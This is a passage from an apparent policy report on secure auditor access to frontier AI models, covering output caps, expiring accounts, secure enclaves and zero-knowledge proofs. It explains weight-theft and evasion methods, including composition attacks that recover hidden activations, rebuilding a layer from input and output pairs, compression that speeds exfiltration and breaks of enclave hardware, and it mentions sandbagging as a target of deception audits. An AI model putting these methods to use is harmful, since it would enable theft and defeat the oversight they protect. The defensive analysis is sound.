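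Bradford Technologies, a software company, sued a former programmer for taking its secrets, then mishandled source code it had received from the defendants under a protective order. The court awarded substantial sanctions, according to Fish & Richardson's *Litigation holds and trade secrets*. The sanctions order, published by Justia, shows that the judge declined to end the case over the mishandling. The remedy was money, as in the Apple case. For an AI developer, a fine on the auditor would be poor compensation for a leaked training method.

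#### Accountants

Companies already let outsiders see many of their secrets. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list financial auditors, potential buyers, security testers and product laboratories as examples, and argue that similar arrangements would work for AI. Financial auditing is the closest match, because a few large firms audit whole industries and so hold the secrets of direct competitors.

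Large accounting firms have leaked clients' confidential information. In 2013 Scott London, a senior KPMG partner in Los Angeles, admitted giving a friend confidential information about clients, including Herbalife and Skechers, which the friend used to trade shares. KPMG resigned from both audits and withdrew its past opinions on the companies' accounts, and London went to prison. In Australia, a PwC tax partner who had advised the government in confidence on new rules against tax avoidance shared the plans with colleagues, who used them to win business from the companies that the rules targeted. The PwC case is closer to what AI developers fear, because the firm profited by selling one client's confidential information to others.

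Leaks have also come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms. KPMG hired one of its staff, and current and former PCAOB employees gave the firm lists of audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG then reviewed and revised the files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would need protection against leaks by people who move between it and the audit firms. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit. Accounting already has a limited version of this rule. An American firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

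The information accountants see usually stops being secret within weeks, when the company publishes its results. Misusing that information can also leave evidence in market records, unlike using a leaked training method.

#### Nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspectors can check a facility without learning how to build one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its agreements require it to protect commercial secrets. Countries can reject particular inspectors. Under a later set of rules, the Additional Protocol, they can also arrange "managed access", which lets them protect sensitive information by limiting what inspectors see, as long as the inspectors can still do their job.

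Inspectors at plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges need to check that the plant isn't making weapons-grade uranium, but anyone who learns the centrifuge's design could help another country build one. In the early 1980s the countries with the technology agreed with the IAEA that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, along agreed routes, and look at pipes and connections without seeing inside the machines. Later, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments for checking plutonium from weapons that would measure a secret object and show the inspector only a pass or a fail. Similarly, an AI auditor who receives a probe's score instead of the activations sees a result without seeing the data behind it.

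In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Developers outside the United States might reasonably have similar worries about evaluators with close ties to a foreign government.

The comparison with nuclear inspections fails mainly because model weights can be stolen without anything going missing. Nuclear inspectors count material, so the theft of eight kilograms of plutonium, about enough for a bomb by the IAEA's measure, would show up as a shortfall. A thief can copy a model's weights onto a portable drive and leave the original in place. The equivalent of counting material would be a record of how many bytes left the building. Stolen weights can also be used as soon as the thief has enough computers to run them, whereas Pakistan needed years of building to turn stolen centrifuge designs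 into enriched uranium.

These precedents favour treating the system prompt, training data and activations differently when an auditor wants to test a model for deception. The auditor could read the system prompt in a room and write down its gist, because a page limit wouldn't protect it. The auditor could search an index of the training data and take out only counts and scores, which the court's rules for OpenAI already permit. To study the activations, the auditor would need hardware that can run a large language model, which the copyright cases never had to provide because a laptop is enough to search text.

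## Read-only access, secure rooms and expiring accounts

Auditors who study a model's activations have to work on the developer's computers, so the developer needs to control what they can do on those computers and what data can leave them. Hurel and colleagues drew up a checklist of controls to go with RUSI's risk ratings. It assigns every technical control to the developer, and nearly all the others to the developer and the auditor jointly.

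| Risk | Technical controls (developer) | Procedural controls (joint) | Contractual controls (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs; sealed hardware for weights; environments that files can't leave | Access limited to the task; session logs; staff screening; rules for storing transcripts | Intellectual property clauses; duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Secrets held in separate compartments; interfaces built for one task; noise that hides individual records | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns (both developer only) | Non-compete clauses; ban on logging data for distillation |
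| Jailbreak | Fine-tuning in isolation; limited access to safety-training components | Time-limited testing; coordinated disclosure | Responsible disclosure agreement |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers by clearance or task | Vetting; coordinated disclosure of dangerous abilities | Deadline for reporting dangerous abilities; legal protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Sealed hardware; tools that catch outgoing secrets | Training; plans for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents; shared security standard |
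| Credential compromise | Multi-factor login; hardware keys; least privilege | Training; monitoring for unusual activity | Duty to report breaches; security check before access |
| Access persistence | Logins that expire automatically | Regular access checks; offboarding checklist | End dates; search for dormant accounts |

Hurel and colleagues based the list on existing research and their taskforce's advice, and they don't rate how well any control works. The technical controls protect only what stays on the developer's side. Once a transcript is on the auditor's laptop, the developer depends on the auditor's habits and the contract, as Anthropic did when Surge left a spreadsheet in an open folder. The list also has no row for model manipulation, although the same paper ranks write access as the riskiest kind.

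### Read-only rights

Read-only rights protect the model from tampering. Computers store separate permissions for reading a file and changing it, so an auditor can be allowed to read the model without being able to poison it, strip out its safeguards or plant a backdoor, even by accident. A thief who steals the auditor's login faces the same limits.

Read-only rights don't prevent copying, because a computer shows someone a file by sending them its contents, and the recipient can save whatever arrives.

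File permissions are a well-understood technology, so they should work if set correctly. The developer can also check that the weights file has not changed by comparing its cryptographic hashes from before and after the audit.

Letting auditors modify a model without reading its weights is more useful for preventing theft than read-only access. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, a 2023 study of what AI researchers need from developers, treats inspecting a model and modifying it as separate rights, either of which a developer can grant alone. For example, an auditor could set one component of the model to zero and see whether the model still lies, without learning the component's original values. The developer should run this test on a temporary copy. The auditor would still leave knowing which component to remove.

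### Research interfaces

With a research interface, an auditor submits an analysis, the developer's servers run it on the real model, and the auditor receives only the results. Commercial fine-tuning services already work this way. OpenAI's customers could send examples to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and use the new version, but they never received its weights.

Interfaces to hosted models have kept customers from simply downloading the weights, but customers could still use OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards, and others recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models from the scores that an interface returned. So the developer has to consider the results an interface returns as carefully as the weights.

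Probes suit an interface because an auditor can train one without seeing the model's activations. The auditor could specify the kind of probe and supply labelled transcripts, and the server could return a score for each transcript.

Requests that look harmless on their own can together reveal restricted data. Suppose an interface never shows the activations for a single input, only averages over four or more. The auditor asks for the average of one activation over four inputs and gets 5, then adds a fifth input and gets 6. The first four values add up to 20 and all five to 30, so the fifth input's value is 10. By repeating this for other inputs and other positions in the layer, the auditor can recover the raw activations the rule was meant to hide. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, call this a composition attack and warn that current AI chips have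 no mechanism to stop it. A developer can make the attack harder by fixing the set of transcripts in advance, rounding the results and limiting the number of requests.

An interface can also reveal the architecture. One researcher interviewed for the 2023 study thought outsiders could map which parts of a model do what without seeing the underlying numbers. Another thought any such arrangement would reveal the number and size of the model's components. If the architecture is the main secret, the developer could offer to run a few standard analyses instead of letting the auditor examine any layer.

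### Mock models

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has proposed that auditors write their tests on a mock system. The developer supplies a fake model and fake data in the same format as the real ones. The auditor can examine the fakes freely, write and debug the analysis code, then send it to run on the real system.

An auditor who develops code on a mock model doesn't have to log in to the real system while the code is still changing. The developer also has time to read the code and check that a result labelled "score" doesn't contain part of the weights. The results can still leak information, and a realistic mock reveals the names and sizes of the model's parts. The developer could avoid revealing these by using an open model as the mock, though the auditor's code might then need changes before it ran on the real one.

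Mock models work best when the auditor already knows what to measure. An auditor searching for a hidden objective or deliberate underperformance usually uses each result to decide what to try next, and with a mock model, every new test has to be submitted and reviewed. The review also shows the developer the test before it runs. A dishonest developer could use the delay to prepare the model, so the auditor should get a fingerprint of the weights before submitting anything and have the developer confirm that the test ran on the same file.

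### Supervised rooms

A supervised room lets auditors work directly with secret material while making it hard to carry any of it out. Charnock and colleagues list on-site document rooms, escorts and personnel screening among the measures other industries already use. The court rules on access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's training data impose similar controls.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a far stricter version in a draft standard that a non-profit task force published in March 2026. The standard is meant to help AI companies withstand the most capable state spies by 2028 or 2029, and it borrows from the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified information. It bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and requires all equipment to use cables. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter unescorted, and they must work in pairs. That clearance involves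 interviews with the person and their references.

An auditor who comes for 20 business days is unlikely to go through that vetting and would probably need an escort throughout. The escort would see far more of the audit than a court's observer sees from outside the room.

A secure room is good at preventing photographs and file transfers, but not at limiting what the auditor remembers or writes down. It therefore protects long documents, whose details the auditor will mostly forget, better than it protects a system prompt or the idea behind a training method.

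### Accounts and logs

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its task requires, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen login. A narrower account might have kept the outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview away from Anthropic's other unreleased models. Least privilege doesn't protect the material the auditor was allowed to see.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend temporary accounts that disable themselves. An account that closes after a 28-day audit is exposed to theft for less than a tenth as long as one left open for a year. Automatic expiry is better than a checklist because it still works after the person responsible for the checklist has left. Expiry has no effect on files the auditor has already saved.

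Logs record who connected, when, and what they opened or ran. They can't stop a theft by themselves, but they help the developer notice one and work out what was taken, provided someone reads them carefully. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers from its own test on the third day.

Auditors have good reason to object to detailed logs. RUSI's checklist makes the developer alone responsible for reviewing query patterns, which is hard to reconcile with the EU code's promise to leave evaluators' inputs and outputs alone. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could log times, file names and the number of bytes sent, but not the auditor's prompts or the model's answers. A third party could hold the full record and open it only after a suspected leak.

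### Marked copies

If a developer has to hand over files, it can put a different hidden mark in each recipient's copy. The mark can show whose copy leaked, as the Miqu model's watermark may have done for Mistral, but it doesn't prevent a leak or recover the file. Recipients may be more careful if they know a leak could be traced to them.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a mark that hides 128 bits in one layer of a model, enough to record when and where the copy was made. Adding it took about a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test whether it survives deliberate attempts to remove it, which a serious thief would make.

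Marks can also mislead. If hackers steal a file from an auditor's laptop, the mark identifies the auditor, whose only fault may be a weak password. A mark is evidence for an investigation and shouldn't trigger an automatic penalty.

The same idea works for documents. A developer could give each auditor a system prompt with slightly different punctuation, or add a few invented records to each data sample. It should tell the auditor that such changes exist, because otherwise a fake record could end up in the findings.

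### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are very large and audit results are usually small, so a developer can cap the amount of data that leaves its machines. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't anticipate the attack or recognise the stolen data.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is 1,000 GB, so a thief copying out 1 GB a day would need 1,000 days. Compressing the file fourfold, which is already common when companies run models, would cut that to 250 days.

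Brown and colleagues found that thieves could probably compress weights much further than that, because they can spend time and computing power repairing the damage afterwards. A model with 1.5 billion weights, compressed to an average of 1.15 bits per weight and given some repair training, scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. At 1.15 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model would take up 144 GB and need 144 days. This estimate is uncertain, because the score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, though it had much less repair training. Measurements of the weights suggested that larger models compress better, but Brown and colleagues didn't test whether the largest ones still worked.

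A cap therefore slows a theft, and how much that helps depends on whether anyone is monitoring for it. If the developer has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

| Form of the weights | Size | Time at 1 GB a day | Chance of success if *p* is 0.1% | Chance of success if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight | 1,000 GB | 1,000 days | 37% | Under 0.01% |
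| Compressed fourfold | 250 GB | 250 days | 78% | 8% |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 144 GB | 144 days | 87% | 24% |

Brown and colleagues estimate 0.1% for a careful attacker, and the 1% column is invented for comparison. With poor monitoring, even a cap that delays the thief by nearly three years fails more than a third of the time.

A daily transfer cap and an expiring account protect the file much better together than either does alone, because a thief can't wait out the cap if the account expires on time. A 20-day audit capped at 1 GB a day lets out at most 20 GB, which is 2% of the uncompressed file or 14% of the most compressed one.

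#### What the cap doesn't protect

The same cap barely protects a single layer. An auditor who records enough pairs of inputs and outputs for a layer can solve for its weights. For a layer 10,000 numbers wide, that takes 10,000 pairs, each with 10,000 numbers going in and 10,000 coming out. At one byte per number, the pairs total 200 MB. That is a fifth of one day's allowance, so a dishonest auditor could have the layer in under five hours.

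One layer holds 100 million weights, a ten-thousandth of the model, and isn't much use alone. Rebuilding the whole model this way would take about 2,000 GB and 2,000 days, twice as long as copying it directly. But a rival might learn something from one well-chosen layer, and its removal on the first morning would already break a developer's promise to keep all its weights secret.

Small secrets are even harder to protect with a cap, since 1 GB holds more than 330,000 pages of text.

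A developer can do better by setting the cap to fit the task. If the auditor needs only one four-byte score for each of 3,000 transcripts, the results take up 12 kilobytes. A total limit of 1 MB for the audit would leave plenty of room, and the pairs for the 10,000-wide layer would be 200 times too large. Thiergart and colleagues similarly suggest processing results next to the model and sending out only summaries, and they say that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

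Public services don't meet that condition. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, or 30 kilobytes. That totals 3,000 GB a day, three times the size of the example model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that strict limits can hurt legitimate users, and suggests compressing the text, which shrinks more easily than weights. It also proposes that the strongest model send only short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text. This second method wouldn't suit an audit, because the auditor would be reading the weaker model's words.

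Capping outgoing data is much easier for an unreleased model that only a handful of auditors use. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that the cap works only if it applies to every outgoing connection from every place that stores the weights. A backup server with an uncapped connection would defeat it.

### What developers say they do

Developers have adopted limits on outgoing bandwidth but haven't published the figures outsiders would need to do this arithmetic. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) lists such limits among the protections for Claude Opus 4, along with a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) says the aim is to prevent theft of the entire weights, which is the loss that a cap can prevent. Anthropic said at the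 time that it expected the limits to become low enough that even a thief who had deeply compromised its systems would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed, which suggests that they weren't yet that low.

Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps at least this set of protections for models that cross its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also publishes a list of security goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, but leaves out some details to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the complete version.

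OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, commits the company to running models in isolated environments with outgoing traffic restricted by default. OpenAI also limits the rate at which authorised staff can reach the weights of unreleased models through an interface, requires several people to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. The framework doesn't give figures for these limits.

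Anthropic's 2025 security standard is meant to protect against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights. Its stated protection doesn't extend to "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request it for a limited time. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could easily fall into the second group, and the standard would then offer little assurance against that evaluator or a spy who had recruited them.

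Keeping an exact limit secret makes some sense, because a thief who knew it could stay just below it. But a developer could let an outside security firm check the limit and publish a rough statement, such as that copying the full weights would take more than a year even after heavy compression.

### What the controls cost

Each control takes up some of the auditor's time. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, researchers could study a model's internals only inside an isolated network, and the developer would have to test and sign every program before it ran there. If that took one day per program, a 20-day audit would allow about 20 attempts, and each coding error would waste one.

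The 2023 study of researchers gives some idea of how restrictions limit safety work. Of its 66 safety papers, 25 tried to explain how models work internally, and none of those relied only on a developer's interface. The researchers used models they or their employers had built, or open ones they could download. One of the 12 people interviewed said that this kind of work currently needs "full code access to the model in some complicated way". Tests of how a model behaves were much easier to run from outside. Interfaces may have improved since, but restrictions are still likely to limit auditors who study internals more than others.

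Missing information can harm an audit as much as missing access. The study describes a paper that attributed a model's behaviour to a training method the developer turned out not to have used. An auditor working through a narrow interface could make the same mistake, so the developer should say how it trained the model even if it won't show the data.

The burden on the developer is mostly staff time, because employees have to review code, run jobs, escort visitors and read logs. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may have few people with the right experience, and that those people may be too busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each audit, and following shared standards so that each contract doesn't need a new negotiation. Developers can also save staff time by choosing controls that several audits can use. A research interface takes a lot of work to build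 but little to reuse, whereas escorting visitors takes the same amount of work each time.

### Choosing controls for the deception audit

The auditor who wants to test an unreleased model for deception needs different controls for the activations, the training data and the system prompt.

To probe the activations, the auditor should write and debug the code on an open model, then submit it through an interface. The developer can train the probe on the layer the auditor picks and return one score per transcript, in a fixed format that holds only these scores and is limited to 1 MB in total. The auditor never needs read access to the layer. If the auditor later suspects that the model is deliberately underperforming, the developer can run the extra training on a temporary copy through the same interface.

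The data sample should stay on the developer's servers. The auditor can submit a limited number of passages, such as the questions from the deception test, and learn whether each one was in the training data. If a result needs explaining, the auditor can read the relevant records in a supervised room. The 1 MB cap would not protect the sample, because it would let out more than 300 pages of text.

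The system prompt needs the least protection, since customers may extract it anyway and the auditor will remember the gist. Letting the auditor read it on screen through the audit account is enough. A marked copy is a reasonable alternative if the auditor has to work elsewhere.

The account should give access to only these three services, require a hardware key and close automatically on the last day. It should reopen for a day or two before publication so that the auditor can check the draft against the evidence, which METR couldn't always do after leaving OpenAI. The developer's log should count bytes and requests without recording the auditor's questions.

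## Prototypes that let auditors compute on data they cannot see

Running the auditor's code on the developer's servers keeps the weights away from the auditor but exposes the auditor's tests to the developer. The developer can then train its next model on the test questions, on purpose or by accident, which makes a good score mean little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong signs of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they examined.

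Until recently, either the auditor had to risk sending its test questions to the developer, or the developer had to risk sending its model's weights to the auditor. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights to keep a test secret, so in practice auditors have taken the risk. Several groups have now built prototypes that hide each side's secrets from the other.

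### How an enclave audit works

Most of these prototypes use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read its contents. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to make a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who copied the memory would get scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

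The signatures allow attestation, which means proving to an outsider what software the enclave is running. As the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each layer of software and signs the list of hashes. Before sending any secrets, an outsider compares the list with the hashes of software they have inspected. This works best if the source code is public and everyone who compiles it gets an identical file.

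Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires start an enclave with a short program that both have read. The program takes in two balances, prints the name of the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Each millionaire checks the signed list before sending a balance.

In an audit, the weights and the tests take the place of the balances:

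1. The developer and the auditor agree to work together, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special powers over it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its signed list of software and checks it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor uploads the questions and the scoring code.
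5. Each side reads the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the code, sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it, and shuts down.

Step 5 is harder than it was for the millionaires because the code can contain secrets. A developer's code for running a model, for example, reveals the model's architecture. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. Software then confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic, that can't send data out of the enclave. The auditor can't tell what the hidden code calculates, but can be fairly confident that it won't pass the questions to the developer.

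The approved list doesn't fully protect the developer, because the result is meant to leave the enclave and arithmetic alone can hide pieces of the weights in a score. The developer should therefore also fix the size and format of the result.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, the non-profit that proposed mock models, tested this approach in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a very small test. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own, and AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. Creating, approving and running the job took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would want to hide.

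Two years later, a test involved real secrets on both sides. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, with questions that Google couldn't read. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Neither auditor could see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

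The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence that the method runs, but not of how safe Gemini is. The pilot also fell short of the design. Google's code for running the model relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace, so nobody could inspect all of the code or check it against an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

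These gaps matter more because Google owned both the model and the cloud. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them, but here the auditors wanted to hide their questions from the cloud provider itself. Google has little reason to cheat to see a few prompts, but an auditor of a less trusted developer should ask for a cloud the developer doesn't own. The 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's cloud, although it used toy data.

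The hardware also reveals a little about the model's size. The machine had a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so if all the weights were on that chip at one byte each, the model has at most about 80 billion of them. Models with trillions of weights need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues name as the next step. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

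Others are adopting the method. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect developers and data owners, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

### What an attested audit costs

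For *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves and published its running costs. These enclaves have no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run AI models, so the team ran Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors and compressed its 8 billion weights to 4 bits each. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic requests.

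| | Ordinary processor with enclave | Ordinary processor without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running without a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and adding the enclave roughly doubled that, to about 48 times the cost of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the total as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the run without an enclave.

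A deception test with 3,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each would still cost only about $87 in the enclave, compared with $1.80 on the GPU. Time is the bigger problem, since the test would take more than nine days on one enclave machine and about two hours on the GPU. Newer hardware removes most of the delay, with NVIDIA reporting a slowdown of under 5% for its H100 enclaves. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

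### Proofs that need no sealed hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct without showing them its secret inputs. It relies on mathematics, so neither side has to trust a chip maker. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, an audit system built with such proofs.

The developer first commits to its dataset and weights by publishing hashes of both. It also publishes a proof that training on that dataset, from a random or public starting point, produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for any function of the data and weights, such as whether any training image closely resembles one of the auditor's own. The developer computes the answer privately and releases it with a proof that it is correct.

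The system turns each calculation into equations that the hidden numbers must satisfy. It can't divide directly, so to prove that 17 divided by 5, rounded down, is 3, the developer shows that 17 = 3·5 + *r* for some hidden *r* that is at least 0 and less than 5. Training needs more accurate rounding, so the team used a similar equation that rounds to the nearest whole number. That improved some models' accuracy by up to 11 percentage points.

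Generating a proof takes much longer than checking it. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights, proving one training step on a single picture took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At those speeds, proving one pass through a set of 1,020 flower pictures would take between 13 and 93 hours. For a small model that recommends films, proving a step took between 3 and 24 seconds.

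The audits themselves could be cheap. To test for censorship, the researchers estimated where a film ranked among all the films that the model could recommend. An estimate within 5 percentage points needed 600 samples and cost $0.42, and one within 1 point needed 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. The sample sizes fit a standard formula,

*N* = ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²),

where *ε* is the allowed error and *δ* is the chance of missing it, here 10%. Five times the precision therefore costs 25 times as much. Checking the flower pictures for copied work cost $108. The most expensive audit trained the film model twice to see how a change would affect its recommendations, and cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million that a large American company pays for its average financial audit. That comparison flatters the method, because the film model covered only 6,040 users and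 3,706 films.

The proofs hide the weights but reveal the architecture. They also don't detect poisoned data, since a proof that a model learned from a dataset doesn't show that the dataset was clean.

Proofs of training are still far from feasible for language models. Schnabl's Llama model has more than 2,000 times as many weights as MobileNet v2 and was trained on trillions of tokens. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes proofs of training as early prototypes and says that training is substantially harder to prove than a model's answers. Schnabl and colleagues consider even proofs of answers orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) suggests building ZkAudit into the software that companies routinely use to develop and run models, which seems more realistic for small models such as credit scorers. An enclave is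 the practical choice today for auditing a leading language model.

### Attacks on the enclave

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) ranks threats to a remote audit by the resources an attacker needs and by how much the threat depends on intent to harm. An employee who accidentally posts a login online ranks lowest on both scales, while spies who work out a model's secrets from a chip's timing or power use rank highest. An enclave is most useful against carelessness, which caused several of the leaks on record, because the auditor never holds a copy of the weights or a lasting login to the developer's systems.

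Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect both sides' inputs. They thought homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, was far from ready for modern language models. They weren't sure that enclaves could handle models with billions of weights, but Schnabl's prototype resolved that doubt within months. They also thought on-site audits would be safer but weren't feasible without an international body to oversee them, because governments would resist foreign inspectors. OpenAI and Anthropic have since invited evaluators on site without such a body, though mostly from their own country or a close ally.

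Researchers have broken enclaves several times. Schnabl and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2021), who learned secrets from AMD's enclaves by watching how the encrypted memory changed, and Schlüter and colleagues (2024), who used malicious interrupts, signals that make a processor stop its current work. De Meulemeester and colleagues (2025) tampered with memory so that two addresses pointed to the same location, which gave an attacker a second way to reach protected data. Stealing a chip's signing key would be worse, because the thief could sign a false list of software and both sides' checks would pass.

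Chip makers fix published flaws, and either side can refuse a machine without the fix because the signed list includes the firmware version. This doesn't protect against unpublished flaws. Physical attacks also need someone near the machine, so its location matters. In the developer's own data centre, the auditor's questions are most at risk, and anywhere else the weights are. The developer's data centre is usually the better choice, since an auditor can write new questions but a developer can't recall stolen weights. It might not be the better choice for a government tester whose questions contain classified material about weapons.

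Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that an attacker would have to break all of them to falsify the result. But breaking any one of them would be enough to leak data. If two makes each had a hypothetical, independent 1% chance of being broken, using both instead of one would cut the chance of a false result from 1% to 0.01% but raise the chance of a leak from 1% to about 2%.

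### Results that leak

An enclave hides its inputs, but composition attacks can still expose them by combining several results that look harmless individually. Suppose one millionaire could rerun the program with invented balances. Each answer would halve the range that contains the other's balance, so 20 runs would find any balance under $1 million to the dollar. A developer should therefore track the number of runs as well as review the code.

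Tlaie and Farrell recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise to results. It guarantees that including or removing any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*, where a smaller *ε* means more privacy. For a simple count, noise with an average size of 1/*ε* is enough. With *ε* = 0.5, a count of 2,000 records would be off by about two on average, which hardly affects an audit but helps hide whether any particular record is in the data.

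Adding noise to counts protects people whose messages are in the training data much better than it protects trade secrets. A rival would like to know what share of the data is mathematics or computer code, and noise small enough to keep the count useful barely changes that share. To keep the share secret, the developer has to refuse the question or accept only a vaguer one, such as whether the share is above 10%.

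In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them themselves, whereas Trask and colleagues' design lets only overall scores leave the enclave. Seeing the answers gives away little about a model already on sale. If the model were unreleased and its filters were off, the answers could be dangerous, and the developer couldn't see whether an auditor was asking for weapons instructions. It would then be safer to have a second model grade the answers inside the enclave and release only the totals, though this would take more memory and introduce some grading errors.

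### Exploring when the test is fixed

Enclave audits, like mock models, suit tests that the auditor has already written, because both sides have to approve each new job. At the 2024 pilot's rate of 28 minutes per job, an audit of 20 eight-hour days could run at most about 340 jobs, and a real developer would review code more slowly.

The developer could speed this up by approving a set of functions and a limit on the total size of the results, then letting the auditor combine the functions freely. This would suit probes and other numerical work, but a supervised room is better for an auditor who needs to read raw transcripts.

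An auditor testing an unreleased model for deception could reserve the enclave for the final run, using questions the developer has never seen. The same run could check whether those questions appear in the training data, whereas an ordinary lookup service would reveal them to the developer. The auditor could also use the enclave for any extra training to undo deliberate underperformance, and the altered copy would become unreadable when the chip destroyed its temporary key.

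### Proving that customers get the audited model

A signed record can include a fingerprint of the weights, which ties an audit result to one exact file. But the record covers only what ran in the enclave, so the developer could still sell a different model.

Schnabl and colleagues propose serving customers from enclaves too. The enclave compares the fingerprint of the weights it loads with the one in a public log of audits, and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed record that links the model, its audit score, the customer's prompt and the answer. Microsoft already runs a similar service and, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Including the system prompt is sensible because the same weights can behave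 quite differently under different instructions.

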